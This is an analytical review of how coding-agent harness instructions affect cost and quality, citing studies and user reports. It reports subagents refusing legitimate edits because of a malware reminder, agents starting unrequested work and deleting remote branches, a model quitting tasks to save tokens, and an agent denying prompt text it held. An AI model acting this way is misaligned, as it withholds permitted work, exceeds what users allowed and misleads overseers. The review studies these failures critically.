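In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. They hosted the model on their own server so that nobody could update it during the tests. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench tasks twice, for 3,500 runs.

The agent used about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases and about 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of 71%. The resolve rate showed no significant trend (p = 0.23), averaging 30.5% and ranging from 23% to 39%. One of the earliest releases, 0.0.14, had the best result.

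The study could have missed a modest improvement. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies that chance alone gives each release's resolve rate a standard error of about 2.5 points, so two equally good releases could easily differ by 5 points. The ten-minute limit per task may also have cut off the later releases more often, because they took more turns. The study's evidence that token use rose is much clearer than its evidence about quality.

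### Where the extra tokens came from

Between the first five and the last five releases, the opening request grew by about 8%. The task descriptions stayed the same, so the growth came from the system prompt and tool definitions. Later releases also took 18% more turns. The harness resends the conversation at every turn, so these two increases compound.

A rough calculation shows how far they go. Let $P$ be the length of the opening request, $T$ the number of turns, and $h$ the text that each turn adds to the conversation. The total input over a run is then about

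$$PT+\frac{hT^2}{2}$$

Raising $P$ by 8% and $T$ by 18% increases the first term by 27% and the second by 39%, so the total rises by between 27% and 39%, well short of 71%. The rest presumably comes from longer tool results or from a few very long runs, which an average number of turns can hide.

If only the opening text had grown, the total would have risen by at most 8%. New instructions may have had a larger indirect effect by making the model take more turns, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues didn't test the instructions separately.

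They did trace two of the biggest jumps to particular releases:

- From 0.1.4 to 0.1.5, tokens per task rose by 52%, from 217,000 to 330,000, while the resolve rate stayed at 26%. One change in this release rewrote the search tools. Another changed how the harness formats tool output before returning it to the model.
- From 0.2.3 to 0.3.0, tokens rose by 131%, from 259,000 to 600,000, and the resolve rate went from 26% to 33%. This release restructured the program's input and output and added support for more languages, which affected both the system prompt and the user interface.

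In the second case, tool calls rose by only 15%, so extra calls can't explain most of the increase. The language support may have lengthened the prompt, but the same release also contained the largest code change in the study. To isolate the prompt's effect, someone would have to rerun the tasks on release 0.3.0 with the old prompt.

Some changes had nothing to do with instructions. A repair to the step that summarises long conversations came with a 26% fall in tokens. Release 0.5.1 changed five lines of default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words, and the resolve rate went from 27% to 34%. (This gain is doubtful, because the paper also gives the earlier release a rate of 32.5%.)

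Qwen Code's developers had more than 300 automated tests, but none measured tokens or success on realistic tasks. Every change that the researchers linked to a jump had passed those tests. The study stops well before release 0.21.2, which added 65,000 characters of tool definitions, so it can't show the effect of that much larger addition.

### Comparing a change with a rerun

Agents give different results even when nothing has changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared this variation with the effect of switching harnesses or models. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs without changes. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%.

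Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions took up 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But over four models and up to 445 tasks, the success rates of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). The effects of helpful and harmful instructions could have cancelled out, and the harnesses also differ in their tools.

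Harnesses did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. This difference, again, isn't an instruction. The most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5.

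LangChain, a company that builds agent software, reports a much larger gain in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*. Changes to its harness raised gpt-5.2-codex's score from 52.8% to 66.5% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. LangChain developed these changes by studying the agent's failures, apparently on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work. Still, chance and tuning probably don't explain all 13.7 points.

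Smaller effects are hard to detect. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a 3-point difference equally reliably would take about 1,200 tasks, or many repeated runs. A company that changes one line of a prompt will often be looking for an effect of about 3 points.

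### The length limits of April 2026

Anthropic added two length limits to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, because the new model tended to write a lot. The limits were: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail."

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. In the source code leaked in March, Barbaste and colleagues found numeric limits that applied only to internal builds. These limits were probably part of this trial.

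While investigating quality complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits in the April 20 release, four days after adding them.

The 3% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size, or say whether 3% means percentage points. It also attributes the harm to the limits "in combination with other prompt changes", so the limits alone might have done less damage. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance, though the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Restoring a prompt from the week before was easy, so the reversal was sensible even if the evidence was weak.

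Anthropic doesn't explain how a limit on prose could make code worse, but it says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. The text a model writes between tool calls stays in the conversation, so the model reads it again at the next step. The 25-word limit on this text left room for "The rounding happens in invoice.py, so I'll check what calls it," but not for listing three possible causes of a bug and noting which ones the agent had already ruled out. The limit on final responses had an exception for tasks that need more detail, but this one had none.

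### Two faults that were not instructions

Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in all, and only one of them was an instruction.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The model thought less before acting |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent became forgetful and repeated itself |
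| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort, accepting slightly worse results in its tests for much shorter waits. It reversed the change after users objected.

The second fault was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted older reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made earlier decisions. The bug got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it.

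Both faults were over before the length limits began on April 16. The limits can't explain any earlier complaints, including the early March reports that started the investigation. These instructions were in the prompt for four days, so they can't account for all of the trouble with Claude Code, which lasted about six weeks.

Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It also said that changes that might make the model less capable would get a gradual rollout and a soak period, a stretch of limited use before everyone receives them, and that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of an internal one.

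As another control, Anthropic added a project instruction to its own CLAUDE.md file that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model. The length limits were a response to Opus 4.7's habits, but they had also affected users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

### Removing 80% of Claude Code's system prompt

Three months later, in July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut more than 80% of the system prompt that Claude Code sends to its newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

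The removed text included fixed rules, such as a ban on planning documents that the user hadn't asked for. An instruction to match the surrounding code's naming, idiom and comment density also replaced the default of writing no comments. Under that default, an agent adding a function to a file where every function begins with a paragraph of explanation would have left the explanation out. The new instruction requires the agent to look at the file first.

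Anthropic moved the guidance on code review and verification into skills. Where instructions about tools appeared in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions, it kept only the copy in the descriptions. It also dropped examples of how to use tools because it found they kept newer models from trying other approaches.

The cut was smaller than it sounds. A shorter system prompt leaves the tool definitions in place, and the captured requests showed that these can make up most of what Claude Code sends at the start. Some of the deleted guidance also returns whenever the model opens a skill.

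### What "no measurable loss" can rule out

In April, Anthropic had also tested a prompt change, found no loss and shipped it. Broader evaluations then showed a 3% drop. The July result is somewhat more trustworthy, because by then the company had promised to test every prompt change broadly and on each model. But it published no scores, number of tasks or margin of error for the July cut, so readers can't tell whether the tests would have caught another 3% drop.

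In a small outside check, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a Claude Code release from a year earlier, long before the cut. Its score was within one task of their unmodified runs, which solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. This fits Anthropic's report that the newer models can do without the old rules. It also gives little sign that the old harness made Opus 5 perform worse. However, a 3% drop on 45 tasks is one or two tasks, so the check could only have detected a much bigger difference.

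Coding evaluations are also a poor test of some of the rules Anthropic was cutting. The company originally gave Claude Code strong guidance to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting files. If an agent without this guidance completes 500 test runs without a harmful deletion, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate of such deletions at about 3 divided by the number of runs, or 0.6%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with six harmful deletions in every 1,000 sessions, which would be terrible for a widely used product.

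Anthropic hasn't published a list of the deleted lines, so it's unclear how many were of this kind. Based on the published evidence, the July cut seems unlikely to have reduced coding ability by much. A loss of a few points would be easy to miss, though, and the coding scores give almost no information about rare accidents.

### Upsun's code-review agent

*Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how Anthropic's report led Upsun, a cloud hosting company, to remove about 80% of the system prompt from its own code-review agent. The main tests ran on Claude Opus 5 before and after the change. Upsun found that quality stayed the same, reviews came back about 25% faster, and the cost per review fell by more than half. The cost of a full pass over its 25 test cases fell from about $20 to about $7.

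Upsun also removed the agent's four subagents, which probably explains much of the saving. Each subagent had reviewed the same code for a different kind of problem, such as security or correctness. All four read the same files separately and often reported the same defects. A single reviewer reads the files once. Upsun doesn't report results for the short prompt with the four subagents, so the saving from the shorter prompt alone is unknown.

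The claim of equal quality rests on 25 handwritten cases. By the same rule of thumb as before, even if none of the 25 showed a new failure, new failures could still occur in about 12% of reviews. Upsun also removed some cases after seeing the results. The short prompt failed five cases that the long prompt had passed. Upsun concluded that these were false alarms, since the long prompt had passed them only because a phrase happened to match.

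Upsun says that its developers had often fixed a failing case by asking a model to change the prompt, and that over several months the prompt had come to fit the cases. That may well be right, but dropping the cases that the new version fails makes the new version look better, whatever the reason. A fresh set of cases, written before anyone ran either prompt on them, would have settled the matter.

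Another Upsun agent, which looks for performance problems, once failed to report an issue it had found. The developers eventually traced the failure to a narrow rule that somebody had added for an unrelated case and never removed. Like Claude Code's old rule about verifying every front-end change, this rule suited only the cases its author had in mind.

Upsun also tried two prompts for this agent. One told it what order to check things in, and the other listed the available data and told it to find the slowdown. Upsun reports that the second did much better but gives no figures.

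### A double-check that added only cost

*Unhobbling agent harnesses* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that changed a single instruction. The test used Claude Opus 5.5 on 44 tickets in a simulated support desk, which is not coding work. When the prompt told the agent to look an order up again after any refund or escalation, the average cost per ticket rose about 23%, from 1.59 to 1.95 cents, with no gain in performance.

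The agent's extra lookups raised the cost, but the exact figure of 23% is less certain. In a second test on the same benchmark, a reviewer model checked every tool call, which raised the cost by 89%, from 1.81 to 3.42 cents, without improving accuracy. The baselines in the two tests, 1.59 and 1.81 cents, differ by 14%. Martin doesn't explain why, and if both baselines came from the same setup, much of the 23% could be ordinary variation.

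The benefit of double-checking also depends on how often something goes wrong. If every refund in the simulation went through as soon as the agent requested it, a second lookup could never find a problem. A real payment system sometimes accepts a request and then fails to carry it out. An instruction to check again might be worth 0.36 cents per ticket there, but we can't tell from this test.

Anthropic's documentation for coding also advises developers to remove instructions such as "use a subagent to verify" from prompts for Opus 5, because the model already checks its own work. According to Anthropic, removing them saves tokens with no loss in quality.

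### Why a rule that helped one model can hinder the next

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) says that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own". For example, developers add a rule to double-check work because they assume the model won't do it otherwise. When a new model checks its work without being told, the assumption is wrong, but the rule stays in the prompt.

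A small calculation shows how the same rule can change from useful to wasteful. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent leaves an error it would not have caught by itself, $d$ the chance that the extra check finds it, $v$ the value of finding it, and $c$ the cost of the check. The rule pays for itself when

$$p\,d\,v>c$$

Suppose a check costs 5 cents per task and finds half of the remaining errors, and each error it finds saves $2. If an older model leaves an error in 20% of tasks, the rule that requires the check saves 20 cents per task. If a newer model leaves an error in only 2% of tasks, the same rule saves 2 cents per task, so it loses money even if the model follows it perfectly.

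An instruction written for an older model can cause problems in a newer one that follows instructions more closely. Developers used to write instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because earlier models didn't call their tools often enough. *Prompt Engineering Gaps* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are more responsive to the system prompt, so the same wording may now make them call tools too often.

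Other rules prescribe a method when the newer model has a better one. Martin's example is long programming jobs, which Anthropic's harness had to split into short stages to keep Opus 4.5 on track. Harnesses also used to tell models to write out their reasoning, which helped before models could think separately from their visible answers. Such an instruction may now cause Opus 5.5 to decline the request.

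Newer models still need instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model hands work to subagents more readily than earlier models, which multiplies the cost and time of small tasks. It recommends telling the model to delegate only large, independent pieces of work, or capping the number of subagents. Opus 5 also sometimes adds steps that nobody asked for, so Anthropic suggests a rule about staying within the task. This advice may well be out of date in a year.

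A new patch can go wrong immediately, as happened with Opus 4.7. The model wrote too much, and the length limits addressed that. But some of the extra text seems to have been useful, so the limits also suppressed that benefit.

Weaker models may still need the old rules. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, planning instructions and tools nearly doubled the smallest model's success on SWE-bench but made no significant difference for the largest ones. A developer who switches to a cheaper model might therefore have to restore text that a stronger model didn't need.

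Alfred and Bob (2026) looked for this pattern in *The harness that decides least wins* and didn't find it. They ran eight small tasks with a prescriptive harness and a minimal one, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5, for 64 runs. Both models did better with the minimal harness. On ordinary tasks, every run passed with either harness, and the minimal one was 13% to 17% cheaper. The failures all came from one task with a 35-second build, because the prescriptive harness stopped every command after 20 seconds. That limit was a setting, not an instruction, so the test is better evidence about rigid time limits than about prompts. Haiku 5.5 may also be too capable to count as a weak model.

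Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to assume that a technique described for a named model was measured on that model, and to test it before using it with another. For a long prompt, that means repeating the tests that remove one line at a time whenever the model changes.

Even then, removing one line at a time can mislead. If a prompt contains the same rule twice, removing either copy may change nothing, so a developer could think both are useless and delete a rule that mattered. If two lines do harm only together, removing either one helps, so both can look harmful on their own. Anthropic may have meant this kind of interaction in its remark about other prompt changes in April. Testing pairs would catch both problems, but a prompt with 50 removable lines has 1,225 pairs, and each comparison needs enough runs to distinguish a small effect from normal variation between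 runs.

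## Reports from users of deployed agents

Users of a commercial agent rarely run tests like these, which require repeating the same job many times with and without a single line. Some products don't let users remove the line. Users can instead find a piece of harness text and describe what their agent did while it was there. Such a report can establish the exact wording and show that somebody's work went wrong, but not how often that happens, because people whose agents work normally have little reason to write one.

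### A malware reminder with no "if"

In April 2026, a Claude Code user opened issue 49363 in the product's public bug tracker to complain about a system reminder that Claude Code added whenever the model read a file. Developers complained about the same reminder later that month in *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of the issue.

The reminder, as one Hacker News commenter quoted it, begins by instructing the model to consider whether each file it reads is malware. The second sentence allows and encourages it to analyse malware, and the third is "But you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." The fourth and last lists what the model "can still" do: analyse existing code, write reports and answer questions about the code's behaviour.

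The instruction presumably meant that the model must refuse if the file is malware, but the text contains no "if", so its meaning depends on what "the code" refers to. If it refers to the malware in the second sentence, the model may edit everything else. If it refers to whatever file the model has just read, as in the first sentence, the agent could never change an existing file, because Claude Code requires the model to read a file before editing it. The fourth sentence slightly favours this second reading, because "still" and "existing code" sound like a list of what the model may still do once editing is forbidden.

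One commenter saw this mainly as Claude failing to understand what it read, but also thought it was a mistake to give the model such a confusing instruction every time it read a file. Both points seem right. A person would immediately guess what the instruction meant, but also wouldn't be given it again with every file.

Earlier instructions were clearer about what to refuse. Zechner found an old system-prompt line, since removed, that required the agent to refuse when files "seem related to improving, explaining, or interacting with malware". *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025) reproduces a prompt captured in December 2025 that specifies what to refuse, such as supply chain compromise.

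However, a model can still refuse wrongly when the instruction has a condition, because it can misjudge a file. Zechner reports that the old malware text caused trouble quite often in C and C++ projects that also contained assembly code, and that the refusals to modify harmless code stopped after Anthropic shortened the text. An instruction without a condition may cause a refusal even when the model judges the file correctly, because the order to refuse seems to apply to harmless files too.

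### Refusals and their cost

*When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code* (Pico, 2026) describes a case in which five subagents running Claude Opus 4.7 were asked to restructure parts of a legitimate open-source Rust project. Three refused to write code, and one produced a detailed plan for the change instead.

Three refusals in five attempts show that the problem was real for this user, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs. The five weren't a random sample of all such subagents, since the user wrote the report because of the refusals. Even if they had been, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

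The Hacker News poster had the same trouble with Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent and its harness. In the affected sessions, all of which Anthropic charged for, the agent spent time and tokens checking each file, concluded that it wasn't malware, and then stopped because it thought the reminder forbade any changes.

The reminder is only about 50 words long, so an agent that reads forty files would receive about 2,000 words of it, which is little compared with the files. The larger problems are the analysis it triggers and the sessions that end with no code. Shortening the reminder without changing its meaning would therefore barely help.

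Some users found ways around it. One told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped checking those files. Another went back to Claude Opus 4.6 and an older release of Claude Code. The poster had fewer options, because users of Managed Agents can't replace the harness.

### Whether the reminder caused the refusals

The wording could plausibly explain the behavior, and the poster's account fits it well, since the agent had already decided that the files were harmless. But the model also changed, since the person who filed the issue was using release 2.1.111, which Anthropic published on April 16, the day Opus 4.7 arrived. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the new model takes instructions literally where earlier ones interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, so users should adjust their prompts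 and harnesses.

That would explain why an old ambiguity suddenly mattered. However, Opus 4.7 also came with new safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, which alone could have caused some refusals. An agent's explanation for a refusal is useful evidence, but it doesn't replace testing the agent without the reminder.

One commenter suggested sending Claude Code's requests through a proxy that deletes the reminder. Subagents could then be compared with and without it, though five in each group would be too few. If three of five refused with the reminder and none of five refused without it, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Six of ten against none of ten would be fairly convincing (p = 0.01).

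### The earlier fix and the present status

The title of the Hacker News thread calls the problem a regression, meaning a fault that has come back. Pico reports that an earlier issue about it, number 47027, ended with the statement "This was fixed in v2.1.92." That release came out on April 4, twelve days before 2.1.111. Anthropic's changelog entry for it doesn't mention the reminder, so it doesn't support the claim, though changelogs can leave things out.

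Anthropic's notes for release 2.1.117, dated April 22, later listed a fix for "subagents running a different model than the main agent incorrectly flagging file reads with ...". This suggests that Claude Code was meant to show the warning only to some models, and that subagents sometimes got it by mistake.

It also suggests another reason why the main agent and the subagents in Pico's account behaved differently. Pico writes that the main agent interpreted the reminder charitably, while the subagents, with less context, took it literally. But if the main agent was running a different model, it may never have received the reminder. Pico doesn't name the main agent's model, so this is only a possibility.

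The issue was still open on April 29, a week after that release. The fix also wouldn't help a main agent that received the warning as intended. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since reworded or removed the reminder.

Pico concludes that better wording can't solve the problem and that agents need cryptographic proof of who started them and for what purpose. AgentLair, the company behind the post, is building such a system. The case only weakly supports Pico's conclusion, because the quoted reminder didn't include a condition, and this most obvious improvement was still untested.

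Harness text can also be mistaken for an attack. In July 2026, Anthropic fixed false prompt injection warnings triggered by "benign system-generated conversation updates." Real injected instructions also often arrive mid-conversation, so some confusion is unsurprising.

### "Proceed without asking"

In July 2026, another user, Milco, objected in *Proceed Without Asking* to an instruction that gave Claude Code too much freedom. The agent had spent a week starting work that Milco had neither requested nor approved. When Milco asked why, the agent produced a passage from its system prompt that begins "You are operating autonomously" and states that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task".

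Milco was there and able to answer. The passage looks especially odd because manual mode was also on by default, and in that mode the harness stops and waits for the user to approve actions. Claude Code was apparently telling the model that the user was unavailable while its own permission system relied on the user being present.

Models don't always describe their own prompts accurately, but Milco searched the installed program and found the passage in two places. The agent is unlikely to have invented the same words, so it very probably received them. On a work computer with an enterprise account, the agent denied having the passage, although the program there also contained it. That denial is weaker evidence, because a model can wrongly say that its prompt lacks something.

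The harness therefore seems to add the passage only under certain conditions. Milco guesses that Anthropic might be withholding it from enterprise accounts or testing it on only some users. Claude Code has had a setting that logs the full text of its requests since release 2.1.111, so comparing logs from the two computers would show which of them received the passage, but not the rule behind the difference.

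It is also uncertain how much of the unwanted work the passage caused. In an article on permission modes, Anthropic describes how its staff's agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, or tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to an overeager model rather than to a line in the prompt. Milco's agent may have had the same tendency, and the passage may have strengthened it.

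### Who decides

Milco added a counter-instruction to a personal CLAUDE.md file, which applies to every project. The counter-instruction contradicts the passage both on the facts and on who makes decisions.

| | Claude Code's passage | Milco's counter-instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Not watching, and unable to answer during the task | Watching, and able to answer at any moment |
| Technical decisions | The agent's, if an action is reversible and follows from the request | The user's, if more than one choice is defensible |
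| Reasons to stop | Destructive actions and genuine changes of scope | Unclear intentions, or new information that substantially changes the work |
| Questions before acting | They block the work | They are correct behaviour |

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a report show dates in the reader's time zone. The agent could convert the dates as it displays them, or it could change how the whole program stores them. The second choice is reversible, because version control keeps the old code, and it arguably follows from the request, so the passage would allow it. Undoing the change would be easy, but the user could first spend an hour reading edits in perhaps fifteen files to find out that a much smaller change would have been enough.

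Milco's rule goes too far in the other direction. There is nearly always more than one reasonable way to name a variable or order two functions, so an agent that followed the rule literally would ask about almost everything. A narrower rule would require a question only when the choice affects something the user will notice or have to maintain.

Milco doesn't report whether the counter-instruction worked. It may have, since project files did about as well as system prompts in the experiments on conflicting sources, but those conflicts were about style. The counter-instruction also corrects a factual claim in addition to giving an opposing order, which should help the model work out which instruction applies.

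### The case for not asking

A passage like this makes sense for unattended work. If a user starts a job in the evening and the agent stops after two minutes to ask which of two test folders to use, the job makes no progress overnight. Cursor describes a milder case, in which a user switches to another window and comes back to find the agent waiting for permission. Cursor therefore instructed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in its prompt to assume that the user wants code changes and to "go ahead and actually implement the change". It strengthened this instruction for its Cloud Agents, which work remotely while the user does something else.

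Anthropic's documentation similarly recommends automatic checks so that an unattended run can finish correctly. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on several plans. In this mode, a classifier decides whether to block an action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets irreversible or destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's environment. If the agent can't make progress, the harness goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

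Anthropic tested auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, among other methods, and found it at least as safe as manual approval on every measure. It also reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. A user who gets thirty prompts in a session may well stop reading them before the end.

These figures support fewer permission prompts, which isn't quite what Milco was asking for. Permission prompts such as "May I run this command?" are about whether an action is safe, whereas questions such as "Should old invoices keep their original dates?" are about what the user wants, which no safety classifier can determine. The benchmark in which agents nearly always failed after not consulting the user tested the second kind. The passage in Claude Code rules out both kinds.

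Companies also differ in how they describe the agent's role. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) finds that the opening lines of Claude Code's prompts had always described it as an interactive tool or agent that helps the user, while those of Codex's prompts called it just "a coding agent". A February 2026 version of the Codex prompt added a mention of collaboration. By July, at least some Claude Code sessions contained a passage that steered the agent toward less collaboration.

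A harness could avoid the false premise by reporting whether the user is there. In *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)*, an unofficial copy of a Claude Code prompt, the harness may send a field that records whether the user's terminal window is in focus. The model should act more independently when it isn't and more collaboratively when it is. The signal is crude, since a user reading documentation in a browser could easily answer a question even though the terminal is out of focus. It would still have correctly indicated that Milco was there whenever the terminal was in focus.

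Users can also choose this behaviour through settings. In November 2026, Anthropic added an option to deny any tool call that would otherwise wait for permission and let the agent continue with something else. The option suits overnight jobs and doesn't require telling the model anything untrue.

### Cleanup and "irrelevant" context

Similar problems appeared in Claude Code's first year. Zechner's September 2025 slides, *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself*, show several lines that Anthropic had changed or removed. One was a request to delete files that the model had created for testing or debugging once it no longer needed them. The slide attributes the removal to Claude being too enthusiastic about cleaning up, which Zechner had marked as a supposition in a blog post a month earlier.

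The line covered only files the model had created, so deleting anything else broke the rule. Perhaps the model lost track of which files were its own, especially after compaction. Zechner doesn't describe any case in enough detail to check this.

The other example is a note that Claude Code attached to the context it added to the user's first message. According to the note, this context "may or may not be relevant" and the model should ignore it unless it was highly relevant. An early version ended with "Most of the time, it is not relevant." Anthropic later deleted that sentence and shortened the rest.

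The note could have weakened the project's own instructions. If the context included CLAUDE.md, as it normally does now, the model would have received the maintainers' rules along with a note saying that such material usually didn't matter. Someone whose agent ignored the project's conventions might have rewritten the file several times without knowing about the note. Zechner's comparison of prompts establishes the note's wording but doesn't measure its effect on how well the model followed instructions.

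An honest report can easily mislead when two things change at once, as in another of Zechner's observations. Claude used to run the ordinary grep command through the shell, where it failed because of a faulty alias on Zechner's computer. Anthropic changed the Grep tool's description to ban the shell command, Zechner repaired the alias, and the situation "improved vastly". The new description probably helped, but the repaired alias would have fixed many of the failures without it.

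### An instruction to save tokens

Harness makers see many more sessions than any single user, so their accounts of failures deserve more weight. Cursor once instructed Codex models, in its prompt, to preserve tokens and avoid waste. The model then became less willing to take on ambitious tasks or explore large amounts of code. Sometimes it stopped and wrote, "I don't think it's worth continuing with this task!"

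The instruction mentions token use but not how much the result matters. An agent can always save tokens by stopping, and the instruction doesn't rule that out, although it seems harmless on its own and most users would approve of it. "Don't read the same file twice without a reason" would have addressed one form of waste without giving the agent a justification for giving up.

Cursor says this happens because OpenAI's models rank the system prompt above the user's messages, so a general remark about saving tokens could override a request for a large piece of work. The explanation is plausible, but Cursor gives no figures for how often the model stopped or how its results changed without the remark. Cursor does test harness changes online. In one test, it tried a more expensive model for summarising conversations and dropped the idea after finding a negligible difference in quality. A similar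 test of the token instruction would have shown how much harm it did.

Codex models in Cursor couldn't send ordinary messages to the user until the end of their turn, so Cursor removed all instructions about communicating during the work. It reports that this improved the final code. Like Claude Code's passage about the absent user, the removed instructions were written for a situation that didn't exist.

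Saving tokens at each step can also raise the total for a task, even without an instruction to the agent. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes an attempt to shorten tool output before the model received it. When the shortened output lacked a necessary detail, the agent did another read or reran the command, and the whole task could cost more. GitHub concluded that it should measure efficiency over the whole task. That measurement would also have exposed the problem with Cursor's instruction.

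### Text that benefits the vendor

In March 2026, a developer found that GitHub Copilot had added a promotional line to a pull request. In the Hacker News thread *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, users traced such lines to a hidden marker reading "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS". The tips recommended connecting Copilot to products such as Jira, Slack and Teams. One user's search for the marker returned about 1.5 million results. An employee of Raycast, whose product appeared in one of the tips, wrote that the team had not known about it.

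Microsoft, which owns GitHub, told Windows Latest (2026) that the tips were not advertisements. It said they were meant only for pull requests that Copilot had created, but a bug had also put them into some that people had created and then asked Copilot to edit. GitHub removed the tips from pull request comments. The figure of 1.5 million presumably includes many pull requests where Microsoft wanted the tips to appear, so it isn't a count of the pull requests affected by the bug.

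The case is weak evidence about how instructions affect the model. The fixed marker and Microsoft's description of a "programming logic issue" both suggest that GitHub's software, rather than the model, inserted the text. If so, changing the model's instructions would not have removed it.

The "Co-Authored-By" line in Claude Code's tool description is a clearer example of an instruction with some benefit to the vendor, because the model writes the line into the user's work. In January 2026, Anthropic also began adding a link to the session in commits and pull requests made through Claude Code's web version. Both show the company's name to other developers. They also help reviewers, who may want to know that an agent wrote the code and, if they can open the session, how it did so. Projects that require disclosure of AI use would want at least the "Co-Authored-By" line.

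Outsiders can seldom tell why a vendor added or removed an instruction. Zechner noticed that Anthropic had dropped an instruction to explain non-trivial shell commands to the user, and guessed that the aim might have been to reduce server load. Anthropic might equally have been responding to complaints about wordy output.

Some Hacker News users suspected a financial motive behind the malware reminder, since Anthropic sells tokens and the reminder used more of them. One called the reminder an insurance policy for Anthropic that users pay for, which is fairly accurate for customers who pay by the token. But others pointed out that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and that wasted tokens on a flat-rate subscription cost the company money.
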